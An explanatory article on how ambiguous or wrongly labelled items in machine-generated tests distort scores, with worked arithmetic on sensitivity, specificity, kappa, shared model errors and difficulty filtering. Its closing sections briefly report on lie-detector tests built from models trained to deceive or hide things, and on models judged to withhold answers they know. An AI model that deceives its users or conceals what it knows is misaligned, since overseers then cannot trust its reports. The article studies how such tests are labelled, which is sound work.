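# Label noise from ambiguous items in machine-generated tests

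## Test items, answer keys and the four outcomes of a true-or-false test

Many tests of AI systems consist of short statements or questions that a language model wrote, each stored with the answer that counts as correct. Some of these items have no clear answer, and a system that treats such an item sensibly can still lose a mark for it. For example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produced the statement "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is stored with the label "true". A botanist would probably agree, because a tomato is a fruit, but a cook could just as reasonably call the statement false. If a system calls it false, its answer counts as an error.

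The tomato statement is a test item, which is a single statement, question or transcript that testers use to score a system. GPT-3 is its generator, the model that writes the items. The stored answers make up the answer key, and a key entry that marks an item as true or false is a truth-value label. Label noise means entries that are wrong, or that give one answer to an item with no settled answer.

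The tomato statement comes from CommonClaim, a collection that Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They asked GPT-3 for facts with openers such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:", and filtered out the output that looked least like factual claims. They then hired people to label 20,000 of the remaining statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Each statement got two independent labels, which matched on 60.5% of the statements. On 27.7%, one person chose "neither" while the other chose true or false, and on 11.7%, one chose true and the other false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, later built a true-or-false test from CommonClaim, keeping only statements that both labellers had marked true or both had marked false. The tomato statement passed that filter, but Marks and Tegmark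 give it as an example of an item whose truth value can be unclear.

### The four outcomes

With "true" as the positive class, every answer in a true-or-false test falls into one of four cells.

| | Item labelled true in the key | Item labelled false in the key |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "true" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| System answers "false" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

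Rejecting the tomato statement is a false negative. CommonClaim also contains "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", with the label "false", so rejecting it is a true negative and accepting it is a false positive. The choice of positive class is a convention. In a test of a lie detector, the positive class is often "lying", which changes the names of the outcomes.

Three scores follow from the counts in the cells:

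- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the key. Sensitivity is the share of items labelled true that the system accepts, and specificity is the share of items labelled false that it rejects. Suppose a test has 50 items labelled true and 50 labelled false, and a system accepts 45 of those labelled true and rejects 40 of those labelled false. Its sensitivity is 45/50 = 0.90, its specificity is 40/50 = 0.80 and its accuracy is 85/100 = 0.85. The separate figures are useful because a system that answers "true" to every item would have an accuracy of 0.50 here, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

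All four outcomes are defined relative to the answer key. A "false negative" means that the system answered "false" and the stored label is "true", whether or not the statement is in fact true. If someone changes the tomato label to "false", the same answer becomes a true negative, and the item moves from the denominator of sensitivity to the denominator of specificity. How much this shifts a score depends on how many such items the test contains and how the system answers them. Medicine, where sensitivity and specificity are everyday measures, has the same difficulty. When nobody can know for certain whether a patient has a disease, doctors compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the right label. The US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on reporting such comparisons.

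### Wrong, ambiguous, vague and subjective

The simplest fault is a plainly wrong key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to reject the stored answer. One such item is about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better contains the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings there, while the one marked as worse covers hierarchy, formal titles, punctuality and the avoidance of criticism. Anyone who knows the subject can correct this key without changing the item.

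An ambiguous item has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. "Vegetable" has a culinary sense and a botanical one, and the tomato statement does not specify which applies. An item can also be ambiguous because it leaves out a condition. In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers turn real yes-or-no questions into claims and compare them with Wikipedia passages. One claim, "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", did not specify a country. The passage paired with it described skunks as legal pets in Britain, so the claim is false there. Five of seven raters thought the passage refuted the claim, one thought it supported the claim, and one thought it did neither.

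A vague item has one reading but no clear line between yes and no. "Leeds is a large city" is clearly about size, but no particular population makes a city large. "Rare" is similarly vague in "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth", another claim from the same dataset. Three of five raters thought that a passage about most adults having four supported the claim, and two stayed neutral. Vagueness is a problem only near the line, so "Tokyo is a large city" is true wherever anyone sensibly draws it.

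The answer to a subjective item depends on the judge's values or taste, so an answer key can label similar items inconsistently. In CommonClaim, "Rainforests are amazing places" has the label "neither", while "Opera was once magical entertainment for the elegant elite" has the label "true by common knowledge". Both are mostly praise, and it is hard to find a principle that would justify the different labels.

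Only the item with the plainly wrong key has a right answer that differs from the stored label. The tomato, Leeds and rainforest statements have no right answer as written, and what can be done about each depends on the reason. An ambiguous item usually has a right answer on each reading, so the writer can fix it by specifying the reading. A vague item needs someone to set a cutoff, such as half a million inhabitants. A subjective item has an answer only relative to a judge, and rewriting it as "Most visitors describe rainforests as amazing" produces a new item about visitors.

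Published work sometimes draws these boundaries differently. Land and Bikel call an item "subjective" if both responses are acceptable and the disagreement comes from a legitimate difference in standards. This category can include vague and ambiguous items. Glockner and colleagues define vagueness as fuzzy boundaries, but their example is "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK", where raters split over whether "can" means "are able to" or "are legally allowed to". The item is ambiguous because it has two readings. An item can also have more than one fault. "Coffee is good for your health" does not specify how much coffee or whose health, and even if it did, "good" would have no threshold.

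### Agreement between raters

The usual check on a key is inter-rater agreement: how often independent judges give the same item the same label. The raw percentage is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement, and A_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and both choose "request" for 50, so A_o is 0.70. The first person uses "statement" 30 times and the second uses it 40 times. By chance, they would both choose "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and both choose "request" with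 probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so A_e is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the two people achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two judges who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The same would apply to a set of generated statements that are nearly all true. Many papers interpret kappa with a scale from Landis and Koch, on which anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", but the cut-offs are based on opinion.

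Even a perfect kappa shows only that the judges are consistent. As Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose two raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Both will mark that statement true, and if they also agree on every other item, kappa will be 1 even though the key is wrong. CommonClaim is somewhat vulnerable to this problem because Casper and colleagues told their labellers to consider what a typical person would know, and two people who follow that instruction carefully may repeat the same popular misconception. Agreement can also hide ambiguity. Both labellers of the tomato statement may have settled on the botanical reading without noticing the other one.

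Disagreement is more informative, but it does not identify the fault either. Glockner and colleagues examined 384 of their claims for features such as vagueness and missing conditions, and tested whether these predicted how well raters agreed. Together with controls such as claim length and negation, the features accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement. Vagueness and missing conditions had the strongest links to disagreement. Wording therefore matters a good deal, but much of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may be ordinary carelessness.

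### Classifiers and simulators

A classifier is a system that sorts items into classes. Many of the classifiers in this literature are probes, which take as input a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Azaria and Mitchell trained a well-known probe in 2023, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work. The probe is a small neural network that reads the activations at the end of a statement and outputs true or false. The test covers six topics, and each time the probe is trained on five and tested on the one left out. For five of the topics, Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from reliable sources and made false ones by swapping in a random wrong detail, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". For the other topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote both the true and the false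 sentences, and two people checked them. On that topic, the best probe of the model Llama 2 matched the answer key on about 83% of items in the original study and 81% in the repetition. The mismatches could be due to the probe's mistakes or to any faults in the key, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to separate the two.

Marks and Tegmark used a simpler probe. They averaged a model's activations over statements labelled true, subtracted the average over statements labelled false, and used the resulting direction to score new statements. This kind of research therefore uses labels twice, once to build the classifier and once to test it. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on template sentences that left little room for doubt, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and used CommonClaim as one of the harder test sets.

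A simulator predicts how another system or component will respond to an item. Researchers use simulators mainly to test explanations of a model, since a good explanation should help someone predict what the model does. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the task, following a distinction by Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, the simulator gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, it gets the original input, output and explanation and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

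A simulator's prediction is correct if it matches what the other system does, whether or not that system is right. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning that the other model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer every time will not work. If a model accepts the tomato statement, a simulator that predicted "true" is right, regardless of whether the statement is true.

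Experimenters can measure the answer key for a simulator instead of asking people for it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They turned experiments like this into true-or-false claims that a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Because "change" is vague, they counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as false if the edit moved the rate by at most 15, and left out anything in between. They also filtered out edits that altered several things at once, and behaviour too unstable to predict, such as a story's protagonist switching from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial rewording.

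### Three remedies

Researchers disagree about what to do with items that have no clear answer. Some think test makers should repair or remove them. In *DIS2DIS*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) had people rewrite claims like "The king of Cambodia does have power" until the evidence clearly supported them. *MUCH* (2025) dropped samples with ambiguous claims, after which kappa between its human raters rose from 0.797 to 0.922. Others think the answer key should record the disagreement. Glockner and colleagues, for example, store the full distribution of their raters' labels and ask models to predict it. A third approach leaves the items alone and corrects the score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates accuracy against human labels from accuracy against machine-made labels and the known rate at which the two kinds of label agree.

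## How an ambiguous item makes a correct answer count as an error

All three remedies address the same scoring problem, which is easiest to see when the answer key is plainly wrong. If a test labels 500 items true but 50 of them are false, a system that correctly rejects those 50 is scored as having made 50 false-negative errors. Ambiguous items work a little differently because they are not plainly false either, so they are covered last.

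### Apparent sensitivity

Suppose an answer key marks 500 items as true, but 50 of them are actually false. A classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 96% accepts 432 of the 450 true items and misses 18. It rejects 48 of the 50 false items and accepts 2. A tester who has only the answer key counts 434 true positives and 66 false negatives, and reports a sensitivity of 434/500, or 86.8%. Of the 66 apparent false negatives, 48 are true negatives.

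For the general case, let q be the share of items labelled true that are not true. The score is then a weighted average over the two groups:

apparent sensitivity = (1 − q) × sensitivity + q × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the correctly labelled items. The second covers the mislabelled ones, where the classifier matches the key only when it makes a mistake. With q = 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.868.

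The word "apparent" comes from medicine. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) uses it for a sensitivity or specificity measured against a reference test that is sometimes wrong. The apparent value can fall outside the range of true values compatible with the data.

The formula can be rearranged to isolate the loss:

apparent sensitivity = sensitivity − q × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

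Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive an equivalent expression in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. The term in brackets is Youden's index, which is 0 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.92 in the example, so the loss is 9.2 percentage points. Any classifier that does better than guessing has a positive index, so a wrong key always lowers its score here. The loss can be large. In an example from Sherwin's *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022), about 10 of the 50 patients whom the reference standard marks as ill are healthy, and a test with a true sensitivity of 91% appears to be 76% sensitive.

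A larger test does not remove this bias. Going from 500 items to 50,000 would cut the standard error of the measured sensitivity from about 1.5 points to about 0.15, but if a tenth of the labels are still wrong, the estimate converges on 86.8% rather than the true sensitivity. A tester who knows q and the specificity can solve the formula for the true sensitivity, though q is usually the harder of the two to find out.

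All of this assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the key's errors, so the classifier must reject the mislabelled items as often as it rejects other false items, and accept the correctly labelled ones as often as it accepts true items in general.

Scoring a simulator can go wrong in the same way. An experimenter might record that an edit changes a model's behaviour when the difference was only chance variation between runs. A simulator's correct prediction of no change is then scored as a false negative.

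### Better classifiers and the ceiling

The table repeats the calculation for classifiers of different quality, each with equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True items missed (of 450) | False items rejected (of 50) | Apparent false negatives | Share due to the key | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90 | 40 | 130 | 31% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 45 | 45 | 90 | 50% | 82.0% |
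| 96% | 18 | 48 | 66 | 73% | 86.8% |
| 98% | 9 | 49 | 58 | 84% | 88.4% |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 90.0% |

As a classifier improves, mistakes in the answer key cause a larger share of its apparent errors, because it misses fewer true items and correctly rejects more mislabelled ones. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, this share reaches half when its actual error rate falls to q, the fraction of items that are mislabelled.

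A perfect classifier scores 90%, so under independence 1 − q is a ceiling. The key also shrinks differences below the ceiling. Raising true accuracy from 96% to 98% halves the true items missed, from 18 to 9, but apparent false negatives fall only from 66 to 58, so a tester could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

Real tests show the same pattern. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and by one of these relabelings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images that one older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in a larger group get wrong. On CIFAR-10, a simpler image test, only 0.8% of labels are wrong, but 7 of the 13 images that remained after one of the strictest screens were mislabelled.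 Guo suggests that this is because the classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image.

The result is even more lopsided for physics questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, they traced 18 of 22 cases to a faulty question or reference solution, 3 to the grading software, and 1 to the model. The review covered only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. Such questions are more likely to have faulty answer keys, so the model was probably at fault in a larger share of all the answers marked wrong.

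The answer key can also account for only a small share of a classifier's errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a classifier called Laya on 1,065 short messages, such as support tickets, that a language model had written and labelled. A second model from another family chose a different label from the key on 37 of them, or 3.5%. Laya scored 86.9%, and only 15 of its 140 errors fell on those 37 items. Its error rate was nearly four times the rate of disputed labels, which puts it towards the top of the table. If it improved to 96%, the disputed labels would matter much more. Khan and Misri note that scores within 3.5 points of the ceiling cannot be distinguished from perfect ones.

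### Items labelled false that are true

An item can also be labelled false when it is true or can reasonably be read as true. The claim about pet skunks is false in Britain but true in the American states that ban them. If the key contains only "false", the test counts a false positive when a system accepts the claim as applying to one of those states.

If r is the share of items labelled false that are actually true, then:

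apparent specificity = (1 − r) × specificity + r × (1 − sensitivity)

If 500 items are labelled false but 50 of them are true, a classifier that is right on 96% of both true and false items accepts 18 of the 450 false items and 48 of the 50 true ones. All 66 count as false positives, so its measured specificity is 86.8%. In a test of a lie detector with "lying" as the positive class, the 48 would be transcripts labelled honest in which the detector correctly found a lie.

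One kind of noise can be more common than the other. Suppose a generator produces 500 items labelled true, 50 of them wrongly, and 500 labelled false, all correctly. The 96% classifier then appears to have a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 96%, so it wrongly appears to be biased towards answering "false".

Some systems do lean that way, however. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024) turned each of 2,290 yes-or-no questions with background texts into two statements, one giving the stored answer and the other its opposite. ChatGPT rejected 47% of the statements labelled true and accepted 22% of those labelled false, while GPT-4 rejected 26% and accepted 18%. Wrong labels cannot easily explain the gap between false negatives and false positives, because a wrong stored answer mislabels both statements, and a model that judged the two correctly would get one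 error of each kind. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that an apparent false negative can be a real one. With GPT-4's rates, a classifier would miss 117 of the 450 true items in the running example and reject 41 of the 50 false ones, so the key would account for only about a quarter of its apparent false negatives.

### When the system shares the generator's mistakes

Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume independence when the new test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms. Machine-generated tests often don't meet this condition, because one language model writes the answer key and another, trained on much the same text, answers the questions.

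Suppose a system makes the same mistake as the generator on all 50 mislabelled items, so it accepts them and gets credit for each one. If it also accepts 432 of the 450 true items, its measured sensitivity is 482/500, or 96.4%, slightly above its real sensitivity of 96%. A weaker system that makes the same 50 mistakes but accepts only 405 of the true items would score 455/500, or 91%, which is more than the 90% a perfect classifier would score. Noise can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and it can put systems in the wrong order. The formula of Subtil and colleagues accounts for this with an extra term for the dependence between the two tests, which is positive when they tend to make the same errors.

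A wrong answer is especially likely to match a wrong key on a true-or-false test. Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong and still choose different options. A true-or-false item has only one wrong answer, so a system that errs on a mislabelled item always matches the key.

Complete overlap is an extreme case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

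p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the 50 mislabelled items come from a pool of 500 false statements, so the generator's error rate is 10%. The 96% classifier accepts 20 of the 500. If the errors are independent, 2 of those 20 are among the mislabelled 50, as before. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of open-weight models, which would raise the overlap to about 9 items and the measured sensitivity from 86.8% to about 88.2%. Shared error at that level hides part of the loss, but most of it remains. Their claims had definite answers, though, and models might agree either more or less often on how to read an ambiguous one.

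Choosing a generator from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' answers from their internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

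In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one model's answers serve as the key. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Using a model as the key inflated the scores of less accurate models, because their shared mistakes were marked correct. It also underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem could grow as models improve.

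The overlap is greatest when a model takes a test it wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate tests and compared each model's standing on its own test with its standing on a human-written one. On average, models gained about 10% of the typical score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, the researchers kept human-written questions and replaced only the answers with the model's own. They also estimated the effects of the model's choice of subjects and its writing style. Wrong labels made up 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage in machine translation was large enough for each model to rank itself first.

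A system can also learn a key's labelling patterns in training. Laya was trained on messages and labels from the same generator that wrote its test. If the key were wrong on all 37 disputed items and the errors were independent, Laya should have disagreed with the key on at least 32 of them. It disagreed on 15. The key may have been right on many of the 37, or Laya may have learned the generator's way of labelling them. The published figures do not show which.

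In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, automated tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter called "edit_only", which the tests required but the description left out, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software. The model had probably seen the real solution in training, which partly explains its higher score.

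### Items with no settled answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the 50 items are false. If they are instead ambiguous, like "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", the 48 rejections are still not clear errors, but they are not true negatives either, because a true negative requires a false statement. An item with no settled answer does not belong in any cell of the four-cell table.

Specificity also doesn't predict how the classifier will treat ambiguous items, since it measures behaviour on false items only. A classifier that is excellent on clear items might accept none or all of the ambiguous ones, depending on which reading it uses. If it accepts 432 of the 450 clear items, its measured sensitivity could be anywhere from 86.4% to 96.4%. Each label in a test counts as the truth, but Land and Bikel point out that items with no stable answer may still be usable as training data,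 where noise averages out over many examples.

A tester can relabel the 50 ambiguous items as false, drop them, or give half credit for either answer. The table compares two systems that do equally well on the clear items. System A, like the classifier in the running example, rejects 48 of the ambiguous items, and System B accepts all 50. The score is the share of answers that earn credit.

| Treatment of the 50 items | System A | System B |
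|---|---|---|
| Leave as true | 434/500 = 86.8% | 482/500 = 96.4% |
| Relabel as false | 480/500 = 96.0% | 432/500 = 86.4% |
| Drop | 432/450 = 96.0% | 432/450 = 96.0% |
| Half credit | 457/500 = 91.4% | 457/500 = 91.4% |

Relabelling is the right choice if the statements are false, but if they are ambiguous, it only moves the penalty from System A to System B. Dropping them and giving half credit both treat the systems equally, but if they are dropped, the 96.0% score covers only the clear items. Under half credit, even a system with no errors on the clear items would score only 475/500, or 95%, so testers need to report that maximum along with the score.

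Relabelling and dropping both give System A a score of 96.0%, so the score alone cannot show which treatment was appropriate. Someone has to read the items, including the 2 that System A accepted, which a tester who re-reads only the misses will never see.

The effect of correcting real data can depend heavily on whether the correction also removes credit that a system did not earn. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 statements, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. They inspected 344 on which at least one of four large models disagreed with the original label and other models approved of the dissenting model's reasoning. Of these, 117 had a wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 were errors by the models. Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this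 task, then fell from second place to fifth among nine. It had done best on the ambiguous items by the original labels, so it stood to lose the most from their removal. But the comparison is not neutral, because an item could only enter the ambiguous set if a large model had disagreed with its label. Other large models were likely to disagree too, and OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 on that set, far below what guessing would normally score.

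Guo's results separate the effect of adding missing labels from that of removing wrong ones. On images from ImageNet-Hard, a test built from pictures an earlier model had failed to classify, Guo first accepted the original label as well as any object the relabellers had found. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only objects that were really in the picture, and left out pictures that contained none of ImageNet's categories. The same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 13% of its answers originally marked correct had named something that was not in the picture.

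## How machine generation produces items with no clear answer

The number of flawed items in a test depends largely on how its makers produced them. A person writing a true-or-false question usually starts from a fact, whereas a language model starts from an instruction and can write thousands of items before anyone reads any of them.

### Labels that come from the instruction

The easiest way to label a generated item is by construction, which means taking the label from the instruction that produced the item. If the instruction was "write a false statement about mountains", the item is labeled "false" regardless of what the model wrote. Suppose the model offers "Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world" as its false statement, because Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller when measured from its base on the sea floor. The statement is true by the usual measure, height above sea level,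 but a classifier that accepts it is scored as making a false positive.

Test makers push generators towards ambiguous items by asking for plausible falsehoods or common misconceptions. They do this because a statement such as "Mount Everest is in Brazil" is too obviously false to separate good systems from mediocre ones. But the more plausible a falsehood is, the more likely it is to be true on some reasonable reading.

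*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early example of the method. The researchers had language models write 154 datasets, many of them about personality and opinions. For these, they requested statements that someone with a given trait would or would not agree with, and used the requested answer as the label. Another model then filtered out items with doubtful labels. Crowd workers agreed with 90–100% of the labels, which is a good result for such a cheap method. At 90% agreement, though, a tenth of the labels could be wrong, as in the running example of 50 bad items in 500.

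Early true-or-false sets, such as CommonClaim and the science sentences for Azaria and Mitchell's probe, relied more on people to supply or check the labels.

Tests of lie detectors use labels by construction in a less obvious way. On a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Test makers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually instruct or train a model to lie and label its output "lying". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or to hide something, and finds limited evidence that these models held the beliefs that the labels depend on. For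 three of the families, the researchers who trained the models had checked only that they behaved as intended.

Instructions have the same weakness as training. A model that plays a character may adopt the character's beliefs during the conversation, in which case its false statements aren't lies. Cooney and colleagues reduce this problem in their own test by keeping only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. A correct answer is evidence that the model knows the fact, but it doesn't show what the model believes while playing a role, so they use the test mainly to compare detectors with each other.

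### Injected errors and missing details

Another common method changes one detail in a true sentence and labels the result "false". This is safe when only one value can be right, as with hydrogen's atomic number. It is less safe for a sentence like "Copper is used in electrical wiring", which stays true if the generator replaces "electrical wiring" with "coins".

Sometimes the altered sentence is arguably true. A generator might change "The Second World War began in 1939" to "The Second World War began in 1937", which is the right date for anyone who counts from Japan's full-scale invasion of China. In longer texts, an injected error may not affect the result. If a generator changes a number in a worked solution but no later step uses that number, the final answer is still right, so a judge asked whether "the solution" is correct could reasonably answer either way.

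Other items are unclear because the generator left out a date, a place or the scope of the claim. "China has the largest population of any country" was true until India overtook it in 2023. A language model learns from text written over many years, so a sentence that was true when most of that text appeared can easily end up in a test without a date. The claim about pet skunks is unclear because it doesn't name a place. "Birds can fly" is true as a generalisation but false as a claim about every bird, and a generator could produce it when asked for either kind of statement.

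Evaluative words can make an item ambiguous even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a generator writes "The bicycle was one of the most important inventions of the nineteenth century" as a true statement, then negates it to get a false one. Both labels depend on how someone ranks the bicycle against the telephone and the railway, so negation has produced a second subjective item.

Questions with open answers have a related problem, because the key may list only one of several acceptable answers. If the question is "Who wrote the novel *Good Omens*?" and the key says "Terry Pratchett", a system that answers "Neil Gaiman" is marked wrong, although the two wrote it together. Trivia collections written by people contain such questions too. Before using one of these collections, Cooney and colleagues had a language model remove questions whose stored answer was wrong or was not the only correct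 one.

### A generator that checks its own items

Many test makers have a model check generated items before using them. If the same model generated the items, it tends to repeat the interpretation that produced the label. For example, a model might label "Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world" false because Mauna Kea is taller when measured from base to peak. When asked to check that label, it will probably use the same measure again and confirm it.

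Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated items have two reasonable readings, and the test maker drops every item on which a checker disagrees with the key. An independent checker that chooses between the two readings at random will disagree on about 25 of the 50, leaving about 25 ambiguous items. The generator, checking its own items, might choose its original reading 90% of the time, so it would disagree on only 5 and leave 45. If both checkers agree with the key on the other 950 items, the self-check has the higher agreement rate, 99.5% compared with 97.5%, even though it leaves more ambiguous items in the test.

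Switching to a checker model from another company helps only if it interprets the items differently. Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different families still accept many of the same false claims. People who check a model's labels may also be influenced by them, particularly if they see the label before the statement and the subject is unfamiliar.

Machine-generated tests can still have very few labelling errors. An audit of MIRROR, a test with machine-generated items, found one genuine labelling error in 420 items, or about 0.2%. If those items are representative, the true error rate is probably below about 1.3%, which is far lower than in many sets written by people. However, a count of labelling errors can miss ambiguous items, because their labels are defensible.

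### Selecting for difficulty

Keeping only the hard items in a test can greatly increase the share that are flawed. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items are flawed, and models fail 80% of the flawed items but only 10% of the sound ones. If the test's makers keep only the items that models fail, they will have 40 flawed items and 95 sound ones, so about 30% of the test will be flawed.

| | Items | Failed by models |
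|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 50 | 40 |
| Sound | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Of the 135 failed items, 40 are flawed, or about 30%. A test maker who keeps only these "difficult" items raises the share of flawed ones sixfold.

For the general case, let f be the share of flawed items at the start, a the rate at which models fail them, and b the rate at which models fail sound items:

share of flawed items among failures = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

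The ratio a/b determines how strongly the filter concentrates flawed items. In the example it is 8, so the odds that an item is flawed rise from 1:19 to 8:19. If better models fail only 2% of the sound items but still fail 80% of the flawed ones, the ratio is 40, and the failed items include 40 flawed and 19 sound, so about 68% are flawed.

Filtering again, by keeping only the items that a second model also fails, further raises the share of flawed items. Sound items that one model has failed tend to be hard, so the second model might fail half of the remaining 95, or about 48. If it fails 80% of the 40 flawed items, 32 remain, and their share rises from 30% to about 40%. The increase is smaller than in the first round because the remaining sound items are harder. Filtering does little to raise the share when models agree with the flawed labels, for example because they share the generator's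 mistakes, since the filter then discards many flawed items.

Selecting questions that models fail to answer can favour items with wrong stored answers, even when people write the items. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, could submit a question for expert review only after leading models had failed to answer it. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted the stored answers to about 29% of them.

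One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the stored answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and the element may be neither a gas nor chemically noble. There is a good case for answering "radon" instead. The models probably got the question wrong because the stored answer is so hard to defend.

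The exam's makers later commissioned a review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a lower rate of expert disagreement, about 18%. The two estimates cover somewhat different questions and use different standards, so the gap is not surprising. Neither gives the share of flawed questions before the filter, so it is unclear exactly how much of the problem came from selection. A 2026 revision, *HLE-Verified*, rewrote many questions and set others aside as uncertain.

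By the same arithmetic, an auditor who starts with the items that strong models fail will find bad labels much faster than one who reads items at random. Land and Bikel's search is based on this idea.

### Why honest answers can carry the label "lying"

The AI Security Institute's audit of Harm Pressure, a set of transcripts for testing lie detectors, suggests how selection can also make one half of an answer key noisier than the other.

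Harm Pressure uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. People wrote the questions, and a rule labels the transcripts. If a model gives the stored answer under several harmless phrasings of a question but a different answer under a harmful one, the rule labels the second answer a lie, on the assumption that the model knows the answer and is withholding it.

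Cooney and colleagues first checked the WMDP questions with a helpful-only model, one that lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. The model judged the stored answer to be wrong on 20% of the questions, found 8% to be ambiguous or to have several correct answers, and found no correct answer for another 2%. It may have been wrong about some of these, but the researchers found a similarly high error rate when they spot-checked questions themselves. They concluded that roughly a third of WMDP may have a faulty answer key.

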